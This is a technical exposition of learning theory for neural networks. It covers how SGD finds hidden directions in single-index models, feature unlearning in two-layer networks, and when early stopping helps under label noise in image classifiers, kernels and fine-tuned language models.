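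The theorem covers a deep network whose layers all train together, but it doesn't show any benefit from training the inner layers. The randomly initialized network already contains a nearly exact copy of every useful subnetwork, and gradient descent only has to give each one a suitable output weight. The network has to be enormous for all these subnetworks to appear by chance.

Depth plays a modest role in the proof. The layers multiply numbers to form local polynomials, and classical estimators attain Stone's rate by fitting such polynomials directly, without a network. In ERM theory, depth helps with compositions because earlier layers can compute the inner functions and later layers can combine them. A network of realistic size would have to learn those inner functions during training, which requires its inner weights to move much further than they do in this proof.

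## Two-layer networks that learn features

The simplest target with an inner function to learn is a single-index model. Its input $X$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and the label depends on the input only through one weighted sum:

$$Y=g(w^*\cdot X)+\varepsilon,\qquad \|w^*\|=1.$$

The vector $w^*$ is the hidden direction, $g$ is the link function and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For example, a patient's response to a drug might depend on a single combination of 10,000 measurements. If the direction were known, this would be a regression problem with one input, for which Stone's rate is $n^{-2p/(2p+1)}$ regardless of $d$. A kernel method with fixed features cannot exploit this structure, but a network can if gradient descent turns its neurons towards $w^*$. A guarantee requires proving that gradient descent does this with a reasonable number of examples, and that further training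 does not undo it by fitting the noise.

### The signal at a random start

Suppose a network has a single neuron that predicts $g(w\cdot x)$, where $\|w\|=1$ and the activation $g$ is the correct link function. Its risk depends only on the correlation $r=w\cdot w^*$, which is 1 when $w$ equals the hidden direction $w^*$. A random start in $d$ dimensions has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 when $d=10{,}000$.

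Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, wrote the population risk as

$$L(w)=\sigma^2+2\sum_{j\ge1}c_j^2\,(1-r^j),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $c_j$ is the average product of $g(Z)$ and the $j$th Hermite polynomial of a standard normal variable $Z$, scaled to mean square 1. Before scaling, the first three Hermite polynomials are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, and they are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $c_j\ne0$. Near $r=0$ the risk falls only in proportion to $r^k$, so a larger exponent makes the landscape flatter at a random start.

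The link functions $x$, $x^3$ and the ReLU have exponent 1, and $x^2$ and $|x|$ have exponent 2. The function $x^3-3x$ has exponent 3, because subtracting $3x$ removes the part of $x^3$ that correlates with $x$. With this link function and 10,000-dimensional inputs, the excess risk at a random start is one part in a million lower than at a direction perpendicular to $w^*$.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD needs a number of examples of order

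$$d\ \ (k=1),\qquad d\log d\ \ (k=2),\qquad d^{\,k-1}\ \ (k\ge3),$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The theorem rescales $w$ to length 1 after every step and assumes a start with $r>0$, as half of all random starts have. A matching lower bound holds for small step sizes. *Limitations of SGD* gives the same count for plain SGD: according to *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), it needs roughly $d^{k-1}$ steps when $k\ge2$.

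A short calculation by Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, explains the exponent. On a single example, the gradient has an average component of order $r^{k-1}$ along $w^*$, but its total length is of order $\sqrt d$, nearly all of it noise. A step of size $\eta$ therefore raises $r$ by about $\eta r^{k-1}$. It also adds a random component of length $\eta\sqrt d$, and rescaling the weights afterwards shrinks $r$ by about $\frac12\eta^2d\,r$. With the best step size, the net gain per example is about

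$$\frac{r^{2k-3}}{2d}.$$

For $k=3$, $d=10{,}000$ inputs and $r=0.01$, this gain is $5\times10^{-11}$, so doubling the correlation takes on the order of $d^2=10^8$ examples. Once $r$ reaches 0.1, doubling it again takes about a hundredth as many.

Most of the data therefore goes into a search phase, in which the correlation is barely above its starting value. The descent that follows needs only order $d$ examples, whatever the link function. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and the link function $x^3-3x$, Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD on 90 million examples, and nearly all of them went into the search phase. SGD succeeded with 1.5 million examples when it started at $r=0.5$.

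### What unlimited computation could achieve

With unlimited computing time, one could test every direction on a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially in $d$, but the probability that a clearly wrong direction fits better than the right one falls exponentially in $n$, so a sample proportional to $d$ is enough. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that an exhaustive search reaches $r^2\ge1-\varepsilon^2$ with about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the link function.

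Like an ERM, this estimator optimises a criterion exactly over a whole class. For $x^3-3x$ and input dimension 10,000, it needs on the order of $10^4$ examples to find a useful direction, whereas one-pass SGD needs $10^8$. Exact optimisation therefore needs fewer examples here, although it failed in the convex problem of Burla and Livni, where SGD succeeded. However, the exact search is infeasible in high dimensions.

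Part of this gap comes from the particular algorithm. In their 2023 paper, Damian and colleagues ran one-pass SGD on a smoothed loss, which averages the loss over random perturbations of the weights. Averaging weakens the signal in the gradient but cancels much more of the noise. With 10,000 inputs and $k=3$, the widest perturbations they allow reduce the signal at the start roughly tenfold and the noise roughly a thousandfold. For $k\ge3$, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of order $\varepsilon$ falls to

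$$d^{\,k/2}+\frac d\varepsilon,$$

up to logarithms. The first term, the cost of the search, is now $10^6$ instead of $10^8$.

They also proved a lower bound for correlational queries, which are averages of the label times some function of the input. The gradient of the squared loss contains the label only in this form. If an algorithm can measure such averages only to the accuracy that $n$ examples would normally give, it needs at least order $d^{k/2}$ examples or exponentially many queries. Smoothed SGD therefore needs about as few examples as any practical method of this kind.

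### Using the same examples twice

The lower bound does not apply when gradient descent reuses an example. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proved that two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples can find the direction for $x^3-3x$.

The first step adds a multiple of $Y_iX_i$ to the weights for every example $i$. When the second step reaches example $i$ again, the neuron's score there contains a term proportional to $Y_i$. The slope of the activation at that score is a nonlinear function of the label, so the second gradient contains averages such as that of $Y^3X$ as well as that of $YX$. Write $z=w^*\cdot x$ and suppose there is no noise. The label $z^3-3z$ is uncorrelated with $z$, but its cube is not:

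$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z^3-3z)\,z\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(z^3-3z)^3z\big]=324.$$

In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, two gradient steps on the same batch produced a clear correlation with the hidden direction, while steps on fresh batches produced none. In convex optimisation, by contrast, a second pass over the data can ruin a good predictor in the worst case.

Reuse helps less with even link functions such as $x^2$. Every function of the label is then even in $z$ and so uncorrelated with $z$. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for these functions, no fixed number of steps on order $d$ examples finds the direction.

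In 2024, Damian and colleagues used the generative exponent $s$ to measure what transforming the labels can achieve. It is the smallest information exponent of $T(Y)$ over all transformations $T$ with finite variance. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states that $s$ is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. Other link functions can be harder to learn. For example, $x^2e^{-x^2}$ has $s=4$, and smooth link functions exist for every value of $s$. Adding Gaussian noise to the labels does not change $s$.

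Lee, Oko and colleagues (*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, 2024) and Arnaboldi and colleagues (*Repetita Iuvant*, 2024) independently analysed SGD that uses each example twice. It needs order $d^{\max(s-1,1)}$ examples up to logarithms, which is order $d$ for every polynomial. The step size matters because it scales the label's contribution to the neuron's score. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that changing the learning rate can change the number of examples SGD needs from the one set by $k$ to the one set by $s$.

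### The gap that remains

For $s\ge3$, SGD with reused examples still needed more data than the best known efficient algorithm, which works with a matrix built from the transformed labels. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) closed this gap with a training method for two-layer networks that combines transformed labels with gradients averaged over perturbed weights. The method needs order $d^{\max(s/2,1)}$ examples for every $s$. In simulations with $x^2e^{-x^2}$, the required number of examples grew roughly as $d^2$, as the theorem predicts.

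These are the orders of magnitude for 10,000 inputs, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Examples | $x^3-3x$ ($k=3$, $s=1$) | $x^2e^{-x^2}$ ($k=s=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | $d$ | $10^4$ | $10^4$ |
| One-pass SGD | $d^{k-1}$ | $10^8$ | $10^{12}$ |
| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | $d^{k/2}$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ |
| SGD using each example twice | $d^{\max(s-1,1)}$ | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
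| Chen and colleagues | $d^{\max(s/2,1)}$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |

For polynomials, gradient training can therefore match exhaustive search up to logarithmic factors. For $s>2$, a computational-statistical gap remains because the data determine the direction, but no known general method finds it efficiently from so few examples. Damian and colleagues' 2024 paper gives evidence that the gap is real by proving that polynomial-time algorithms in the statistical query framework need order $d^{s/2}$ examples. In this framework, an algorithm can access the data only through approximate averages of any functions of the input and label. A second lower bound covers all polynomial-time algorithms but depends on an unproved conjecture about low-degree polynomials. However, algorithms based on integer lattices can succeed with fewer examples when the labels have no noise and the link function is periodic.

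Extra structure in the direction also narrows the gap. If only $q$ of the inputs matter, and $q$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$, Chen and colleagues' result requires on the order of $q^s$ examples. With ten relevant inputs out of 10,000 and $s=4$, that is $10^4$ instead of $10^8$.

Most of these methods were designed for the proofs, and several treat the inner weights differently from ordinary training. The results show that gradients contain enough information to find the direction, but they do not cover networks that keep training on the same noisy examples long after finding the direction.

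### Three phases of training

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed a network through the whole of training, up to the point where it fits every noisy label. The network has $m$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad\|w_i\|=1,$$

with activation $\phi$, and gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers. The link function has information exponent 1, so the direction is easy to find. The number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, $n=\kappa md$, with $\kappa=0.3$ in the main examples. Every output weight $a_i$ starts at the same constant, which does not depend on $m$. In the unit of time used here, a neuron can change by an amount of order 1 in one unit.

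For large $m$, training has three phases:

1. **Times of order 1.** The neurons turn towards the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and the generalization gap is negligible.
2. **Times between order 1 and order $m$.** The training error falls slowly and the output weights grow. The gap widens but stays small, and the test error remains roughly constant.
3. **Times of order $m$ and beyond.** The training error falls to zero and the test error rises. The neurons lose their correlation with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

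Two equations describe the first phase when the target is itself a neuron with activation $\phi$. Let $h(q)$ be the average product of the outputs of two neurons whose weight vectors have correlation $q$, with activations that average zero. All neurons then share one output weight $a$ and one correlation $r$ with $w^*$, and in the limit of infinite width

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\kappa a(1-r^2)\big(h'(r)-a\,r\,h'(r^2)\big),\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\kappa\big(h(r)-a\,h(r^2)\big).$$

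At $r=0$ the first right-hand side is $\kappa a h'(0)$. This is positive when the activation has a linear part, so the neurons start turning immediately, without a long search. The solution converges to $a=r=1$, where the network equals the target and only the label noise contributes to the test error.

### Why overfitting comes later in wider networks

A network with small output weights cannot fit noise. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, its ability to match random labels is at most a constant times

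$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|a_i|\;\sqrt{\frac dn}=\frac{\text{average }|a_i|}{\sqrt{\kappa m}}.$$

A network can fit noise of standard deviation $\tau$ exactly only if this quantity is at least $\tau$. With $\tau=0.3$, $\kappa=0.3$ and the constant set to 1, the average output weight must be at least 1.6 for a network of 100 neurons and 16 for a network of 10,000.

After the first phase, the output weights initially grow at a rate of only about $1/m$. The time they need to become large enough therefore increases with $m$, while the time needed to learn the features is of order 1 at any width. The comparison keeps $n/(md)$ fixed, so a wider network also has proportionally more data.

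The output weights change so slowly that the rest of the network keeps adjusting to them. At each moment in the last phase, the training and test errors are therefore close to those of a network whose output weights are frozen at their current size. Once those weights are of order $\sqrt m$, a correlation of order $1/\sqrt m$ between the neurons and the hidden direction is enough to reproduce the linear part of the target, and the neurons' remaining degrees of freedom fit noise.

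One of Montanari and Urbani's examples has $h(q)=0.9q+q^3/6$ and $\tau=0.3$. The following values, which measure half the mean squared error on new examples, come from their formulas for large $m$:

| Predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.58 |
| Network at the end of the first phase | 0.045 |
| Network after fitting all the labels | between 0.13 and 0.15 |

The final network is still much better than predicting zero, because it keeps the linear part of the target. It has lost the nonlinear part, which it could represent only while its neurons pointed in the hidden direction. Its error equals that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

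Early stopping preserves the learned features. A range of stopping times works almost equally well, and this range widens with $m$, so a rough choice based on a validation set should be enough.

Initialization matters as much as the stopping time. If the output weights are initialized at order $\sqrt m$, as in the kernel regime, the network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target. After that, the neurons move only in directions unrelated to $w^*$, so the network never learns the target's features, and its test error stays above the noise level no matter when training stops.

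### How the calculation works and what is rigorous

Montanari and Urbani used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. It tracks a few summary quantities rather than every weight: the output weights, the correlations of the neurons with $w^*$, and the overlaps between weight vectors at two different times. As $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, these quantities stop depending on the particular sample and satisfy a closed set of equations. The equations have memory because gradient descent reuses the data, so each gradient depends on the effects of earlier ones. One-pass SGD has no such memory, so it is easier to analyse.

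When all output weights start at the same value, all neurons behave alike, and only four unknown functions remain. Montanari and Urbani solved the equations numerically for increasing widths and expanded them for large $m$.

Their equations are exact for a simplified model. For a given example, the prediction error is a random function of the network's weights, and they replaced it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance to make the large-width analysis manageable. In simulations, ordinary two-layer networks with 200 inputs, trained by SGD, followed the predicted curves closely.

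Two statements about the real network have full proofs. For bounded activations and suitably smooth functions, the generalization gap at time $t$ is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m},$$

where $a_0\geq1$ bounds the starting output weights and $C$ and $a_1$ do not depend on $m$. The proof bounds how fast each output weight can grow and then limits the complexity of the network. The gap therefore vanishes for large $m$ as long as $t$ grows more slowly than $m^{1/4}$. For 10,000 neurons, $m^{1/4}$ is 10, while the mean-field calculation puts overfitting at times of order 10,000.

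The other theorem shows that the equations for the first phase describe the real network accurately up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$, which is about 2.4 for a million neurons if the constant is 1. The evidence for the long plateau, the eventual overfitting and the loss of features comes only from the Gaussian approximation and simulations. Even within that approximation, the numerical solutions do not determine exactly how the onset of overfitting scales with $m$.

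### What stopped training keeps small

Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation*, looked for a penalty that early stopping imposes on such networks, like the ridge penalty in linear models. They describe an infinitely wide network by the distribution $\mu$ of its neurons' weights, and training as gradient flow with respect to the Wasserstein distance. This distance, $W_2(\mu,\nu)$, is the smallest root-mean-square distance the neurons have to move to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$.

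They recast training as a control problem, in which the neurons choose their velocities to trade a lower loss against the cost of moving. If training stops at a short time $T$, the resulting distribution nearly minimises

$$\Phi_T(\nu)=\hat L_n(\nu)+\frac{1}{2T}W_2(\mu_0,\nu)^2,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution. This has the same form as the ridge objective with $\lambda=1/T$, except that it penalises movement from the start instead of the size of the weights.

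The theorem is weaker than it looks because it allows an error of order $T$, and for small $T$ the minimum of $\Phi_T$ lies only order $T$ below the starting loss. The untrained network satisfies the same inequality with the same constant. A simulation gives better support for the penalty. In it, gradient descent and a direct, approximate minimiser of a similar objective moved the neurons by similar distances. Acciaio and colleagues call this evidence supportive rather than definitive.

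A bound on the movement itself holds for every $T$. As in Kohler's proof, the fall in the loss limits how far the neurons can move:

$$W_2(\mu_0,\mu_T)^2\le T\,\big(\hat L_n(\mu_0)-\hat L_n(\mu_T)\big).$$

With a starting loss of 0.5, the neurons move by at most 0.22 in root mean square by $T=0.1$, and by at most 2.2 by $T=10$. Acciaio and colleagues also bound the mean squared size of the weights, but their bound includes a factor of $e^T$. If the weights start with mean square 1, their bound at $T=10$ is about 33,000, while combining the movement bound with the triangle inequality gives 10.5.

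These results do not yet guarantee generalization. Acciaio and colleagues connect movement to the generalization gap through algorithmic stability, but only heuristically. Their theory also covers training without early stopping. If the flow converges to a global minimum, it reaches a minimum nearest to the start, under a distance that weights movement more heavily where the loss is steep. This distance depends on the data and the loss, and the theorem does not guarantee that the nearest minimum predicts well.

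Combined with Bartlett's theorem, however, the movement argument gives a rigorous result for the finite network of Montanari and Urbani, without a Gaussian approximation. By time $t$, the output weights have moved by at most $\sqrt{\kappa t\,\hat L_n(f_0)}$ on average, where $f_0$ is the untrained network. The network's ability to match noise is then at most of order $\sqrt{(1+t)/m}$, and fitting noise can lower the training loss below the noise level by at most the same order. A network with $m$ neurons therefore cannot fit a substantial part of the noise before a time of order $m$. The argument does not show that the network must overfit afterwards, and some image classifiers trained on noisy labels never do.

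## Image classifiers trained on noisy labels

Memorising wrong labels can make a network predict worse, but it does not always do so. On clustered data, gradient descent provably learns the correct labels first, so a network does not fit the wrong ones if training stops early enough. In recent experiments, however, large, deep image classifiers reached their lowest test error only after memorising every random label.

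### Clustered data

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) assumes that the inputs have length 1 and form $K$ clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster's centre, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Each class is labelled with a number between −1 and 1, and the numbers for different classes are at least $\delta$ apart. In each cluster, up to a fraction $\rho$ of the training labels may be wrong, in any pattern.

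The network has one hidden layer of $k$ neurons with a smooth activation, and gradient descent trains the inner weights on the squared loss. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix of the cluster centres, which is larger when the centres are easier to tell apart. Let $\|C\|$ be the largest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the centres. The theorem requires

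$$\rho\le\frac\delta8,\qquad \varepsilon_0\le c\,\frac{\delta\lambda^2}{K^2},\qquad k\ge C'\,\frac{K^2\|C\|^4}{\lambda^4}$$

for constants $c$ and $C'$. After a number of steps of order $\|C\|^2/\lambda$, the class nearest to the network's prediction is then, with high probability, the true class at every point within $\varepsilon_0$ of a centre. This includes the training examples with wrong labels. The required width does not depend on the number of examples.

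With two classes, coded as −1 and 1, the theorem tolerates wrong labels on up to a quarter of each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, the gap $\delta$ between adjacent labels is 2/9, and the tolerated fraction is less than 3%. The limit makes sense because a fraction $\rho$ of wrong labels shifts a cluster's average label by at most $2\rho\le\delta/4$. That is half the distance to the midpoint between two adjacent classes.

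The proof uses the network's Jacobian, a matrix whose rows each hold the derivatives of the prediction on one training example with respect to all the weights. Inputs in the same cluster have nearly identical rows, so the Jacobian has about $K$ large singular values, and the rest are close to zero. The left singular vectors with large singular values have nearly equal entries for all examples in a cluster. Gradient descent fits the labels along each left singular vector at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value.

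Suppose 90 examples in a cluster of 100 have the correct label, +1, and ten have the wrong label, −1. The average label, 0.8, lies in the large directions. The deviations from it, +0.2 for the correct labels and −1.8 for the wrong ones, sum to zero over the cluster and lie in the small directions. Gradient descent therefore soon predicts about 0.8 for all 100 examples, which classifies the ten mislabelled ones correctly. It takes much longer to fit the deviations.

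Memorisation also requires the weights to move further. Giving two inputs $\varepsilon_0$ apart labels that are $\delta$ apart requires the weights to move a distance of order at least $\delta/\varepsilon_0$. Under the theorem's conditions, this distance is at least of order $K^2/\lambda^2$, while the stopped network's weights have moved only about $\sqrt{K/\lambda}$.

Li and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in real images. They gave random labels to half of a training set of handwritten digits and trained a convolutional network on the full set. When they stopped training early, the network assigned nearly all the training images to their true classes. For a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

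The theorem's data is much more neatly clustered than photographs are, and its network stays close to its starting weights. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved a similar two-stage result for a two-layer convolutional network that learns features. Each input has a signal patch, which determines the true label, and a patch of Gaussian noise. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every training example by its true label. By the time the training loss is close to zero, it has memorised a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the test error is at least 10%.

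This lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution. Each test input contains a noise patch from the training set with fresh noise added, so what the network memorised about that patch affects its prediction. The theorem also assumes a dimension of order at least $n^2$. In that many dimensions, a newly drawn patch would be nearly perpendicular to all the training patches, and the memorised noise would probably do little harm.

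### Test error that falls twice

In both theorems, test error falls and then may rise if training continues. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that it can then fall again, which they called epoch-wise double descent. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Their main experiments trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the network's width, replaced up to 20% of the training labels with random incorrect ones, and trained for 4,000 epochs.

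With 20% label noise, the curves depended on the size of the network:

- In small networks, which could not fit the training set, test error fell throughout training.
- In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose until the network had nearly fitted the training set, and then fell again.

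With 10% label noise, the final error was sometimes lower than the first minimum. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 showed no second descent without added noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no double descent at any width with less than about 2.5% label noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues explained these curves using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Training for longer raises this number. They conjectured that test error may get worse only while this number is close to the size of the training set. On this view, early stopping helps only in a narrow range of cases.

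Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, gave a different explanation, which applies even to least squares. The risk in least squares is a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each direction. If the directions have very different eigenvalues, these curves reach their minima at very different times.

Take two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, each with a signal that contributes 1 to the variance of the labels, and set $\sigma^2/n=0.5$. The formula for the excess risk in least squares then gives:

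| Training time | Strong direction | Weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 110 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A rule that stops at the first rise in test error would stop at about 1.1 and miss the much better predictor at 110. If the weak direction had a step size 100 times as large, both curves would reach their minimum at the same time, and the total would be 0.67.

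Heckel and Yilmaz tried this remedy on a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet18, using CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. In the five-layer network, the last layer learned faster than the others. Using a smaller step size for that layer, or for the later half of the layers in ResNet18, removed the double descent. In the five-layer network, it also reduced the lowest test error reached during training. Double descent can therefore result from parts of a network learning at different speeds, and in that case adjusting the speeds can achieve a lower test error than early stopping alone, whatever the stopping time.

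### Better predictions after memorisation

In these experiments, any label could be wrong, so the effect of memorising wrong labels was hard to separate from the effect of learning the correct ones. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, measured the two effects separately. Their training set has 7,000 images from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" by coin flip. The test error is the error rate on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. The memorisation error is the share of training automobiles for which the network does not reproduce the random label.

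They compared six designs. In the simplest, the convolutional filters keep their random starting values and training changes only the output layer. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two deeper residual networks with shortcuts like those of ResNet18. Each design came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per training image. They trained the networks with SGD on the squared loss for 1,500 epochs, with a constant step size and no other regularisation. Most curves average about 30 runs from different random starts.

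In the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, test error eventually rose as the memorisation error fell. The larger deep networks showed essentially no such rise. They reached their best test error after memorising all 1,400 random labels, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit.

Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could memorise them without disturbing its predictions for the other two classes. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs. About half of these labels are correct by chance, so roughly 10% of the training set is mislabelled. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again had their lowest average test error after memorising all the random labels, although for some designs the error rose visibly afterwards.

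They also varied the training procedure:

- **Loss and data augmentation.** Five networks with about 2.7 million weights each trained on the logistic loss with randomly shifted and mirrored images and a changing step size, most of them for 2,000 epochs.
- **Optimiser.** They halved the step size, used larger batches, removed momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), or replaced SGD with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight.
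- **Data.** The training set ranged from 1,536 to 9,216 images, and the share of random labels from 0 to 80%.

The level of the test error changed considerably, but the large deep networks still showed little late deterioration.

These results concern one small task with two classes and training runs of finite length. The networks matched every random label, but their squared loss was still above zero after 1,500 epochs, so they had not fully interpolated the data. The experiments measured only the error rate on new images, not how reliable the predicted probabilities were. The logistic loss kept falling during training as the networks grew more confident about labels they already predicted correctly. As in logistic regression, this can make the probabilities overconfident without changing the error rate.

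### A kernel model with an exact answer

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that training to interpolation is best in one model. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels are given by the sign of a linear function of the input, and the rest are coin flips. Gradient flow trains a kernel predictor with $k(x,x')=h(x\cdot x'/d)$ for a smooth function $h$, and $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion.

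Two different inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $x\cdot x'/d$ is close to zero and only the linear part of $h$ matters for them. For an input compared with itself, the kernel takes the full value $h(1)$. Up to a constant that does not affect the classification errors in the limit, the kernel matrix is therefore close to

$$h'(0)\Big(\frac{XX^\top}{d}+b\,I\Big),\qquad b=\frac{h(1)-h(0)-h'(0)}{h'(0)}.$$

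The first part lets the predictor learn the linear rule. The second part links each training input only to itself, so the predictor can memorise a label without affecting its predictions for other inputs. The balance $b$ between the two parts is the only property of the kernel that determines whether stopping helps.

For new inputs, gradient flow uses the fraction

$$\frac{s}{s+b}\Big(1-e^{-\tau(s+b)}\Big)$$

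of the least-squares weight in a direction where $XX^\top/d$ has eigenvalue $s$, with $\tau$ the rescaled training time. At convergence the fraction is $s/(s+b)$, which is the filter of ridge regression with penalty $b$. The kernel fits every training label exactly, but on new inputs it predicts like a linear model with a ridge penalty. The weak directions act as a penalty in much the same way in benign overfitting.

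The best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. The linear rule explains a share $a^2$ of the labels' variance, where $a=(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so this ratio is

$$b_c=\frac{1-a^2}{a^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1.$$

With 20% random labels, $b_c$ is 1.45. Even without random labels it is 0.57, because a linear function cannot match labels of +1 and −1 exactly.

There are three regimes:

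- **If $b<b_c$, training has to stop early.** The built-in penalty is too weak. At convergence, weak directions add the most variance for each unit of signal, and gradient flow fits them last, so test error eventually rises.
- **If $b>b_c$, test error falls until interpolation, but the result is not the best possible.** The built-in penalty is too strong. The weak directions now add the least variance for each unit of signal, so fitting them last still helps.
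- **If $b=b_c$, interpolation is optimal.** The final predictor has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

For the Gaussian kernel, $h(r)=e^{-\beta(1-r)}$ and $b=(e^\beta-1-\beta)/\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the kernel narrower, which strengthens memorisation. With 20% random labels, the theorem gives:

| $\beta$ | $b$ | Best time to stop | Lowest test error along the path |
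|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | before convergence | above the optimum |
| 1.59 | 1.45 | at convergence | the optimum |
| 2.5 | 3.47 | at convergence | above the optimum |

The boundary between the regimes does not depend on $n/d$ or the size of the starting weights. In an example with $b=1.89$, stopping early helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random. Even then, the gains marked in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's plot are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

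The optimal kernel has exactly the right amount of regularisation built in, so the model does not show that regularisation is unnecessary under label noise. If $b$ is too small, an explicit ridge penalty can supply the missing regularisation and reach the same lowest test error without fitting every label. As in least squares, early stopping comes close to tuned ridge but cannot match it.

The critical kernel's path resembles those of the large deep networks, but the model does not explain why they behave this way, because its kernel is fixed while the networks learn their features, and it has no equivalent of depth. A network whose test error never rises is also not necessarily at the optimum, since kernels with too strong a penalty produce the same pattern. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments with Gaussian kernels on CIFAR-10 images, a kernel that gained little from early stopping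 did not necessarily have the lowest test error.

### Implications for theorems that recommend stopping

The experiments do not contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees good predictions at a particular time but does not prove that they get worse later. Most guarantees for stopped networks have this form. Their proofs limit how far the weights can move, but a network may still predict well after its weights have moved farther.

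Results that prove memorisation does harm concern simpler models or special data, such as linear classifiers with many uninformative directions, interpolation rules with a single input variable, and the two-layer network of Han and colleagues. Montanari and Urbani's feature unlearning also occurs in a shallow network. The two-layer convolutional network in the cats-and-dogs experiment got worse late in training, as these results would suggest, but no theorem yet explains why the deeper networks did not get worse.

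In the first epochs of training, networks can memorise wrong labels faster than they fit correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this for networks trained on arithmetic tasks with all the data at each step, and for a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Early stopping cannot separate correct from wrong labels if the network learns the wrong ones first.

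In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, learned in the usual order, picking up the general rule before memorising the errors. After 4,000 steps, they gave the correct sum for almost all the training problems that had wrong answers. For example, they answered 5485 for 3012 + 2473, although the training data gave a different answer. They later memorised the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly.

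When early stopping matters, a validation set with noisy labels can be good enough. If the label errors are random, the error rate on noisy labels is on average a rescaled version of the true error rate, so both are lowest at the same epoch. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested this on fully connected networks with noise levels from 20% to 80%. Choosing the stopping point with 1,000 noisy validation examples gave test accuracy that was on average 0.8 percentage points below that of the best epoch. A rule based on the peak of a complexity measure worked about as well with up to 40% noise, but over the whole range it lost 22 points on average.

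### Fine-tuning language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured how wrong labels affect language models that have already been trained and are then trained further, or fine-tuned, to classify reviews as positive or negative. For Qwen2, a model with half a billion weights, accuracy fell from 94.4% with clean labels to 90.7% with 20% of labels flipped and 57.7% with 40% flipped. Llama-2, with seven billion weights, reached 85.1% with 40% flipped. The experiment did not compare stopping times, so we cannot tell how much of this loss stopping earlier would have avoided.

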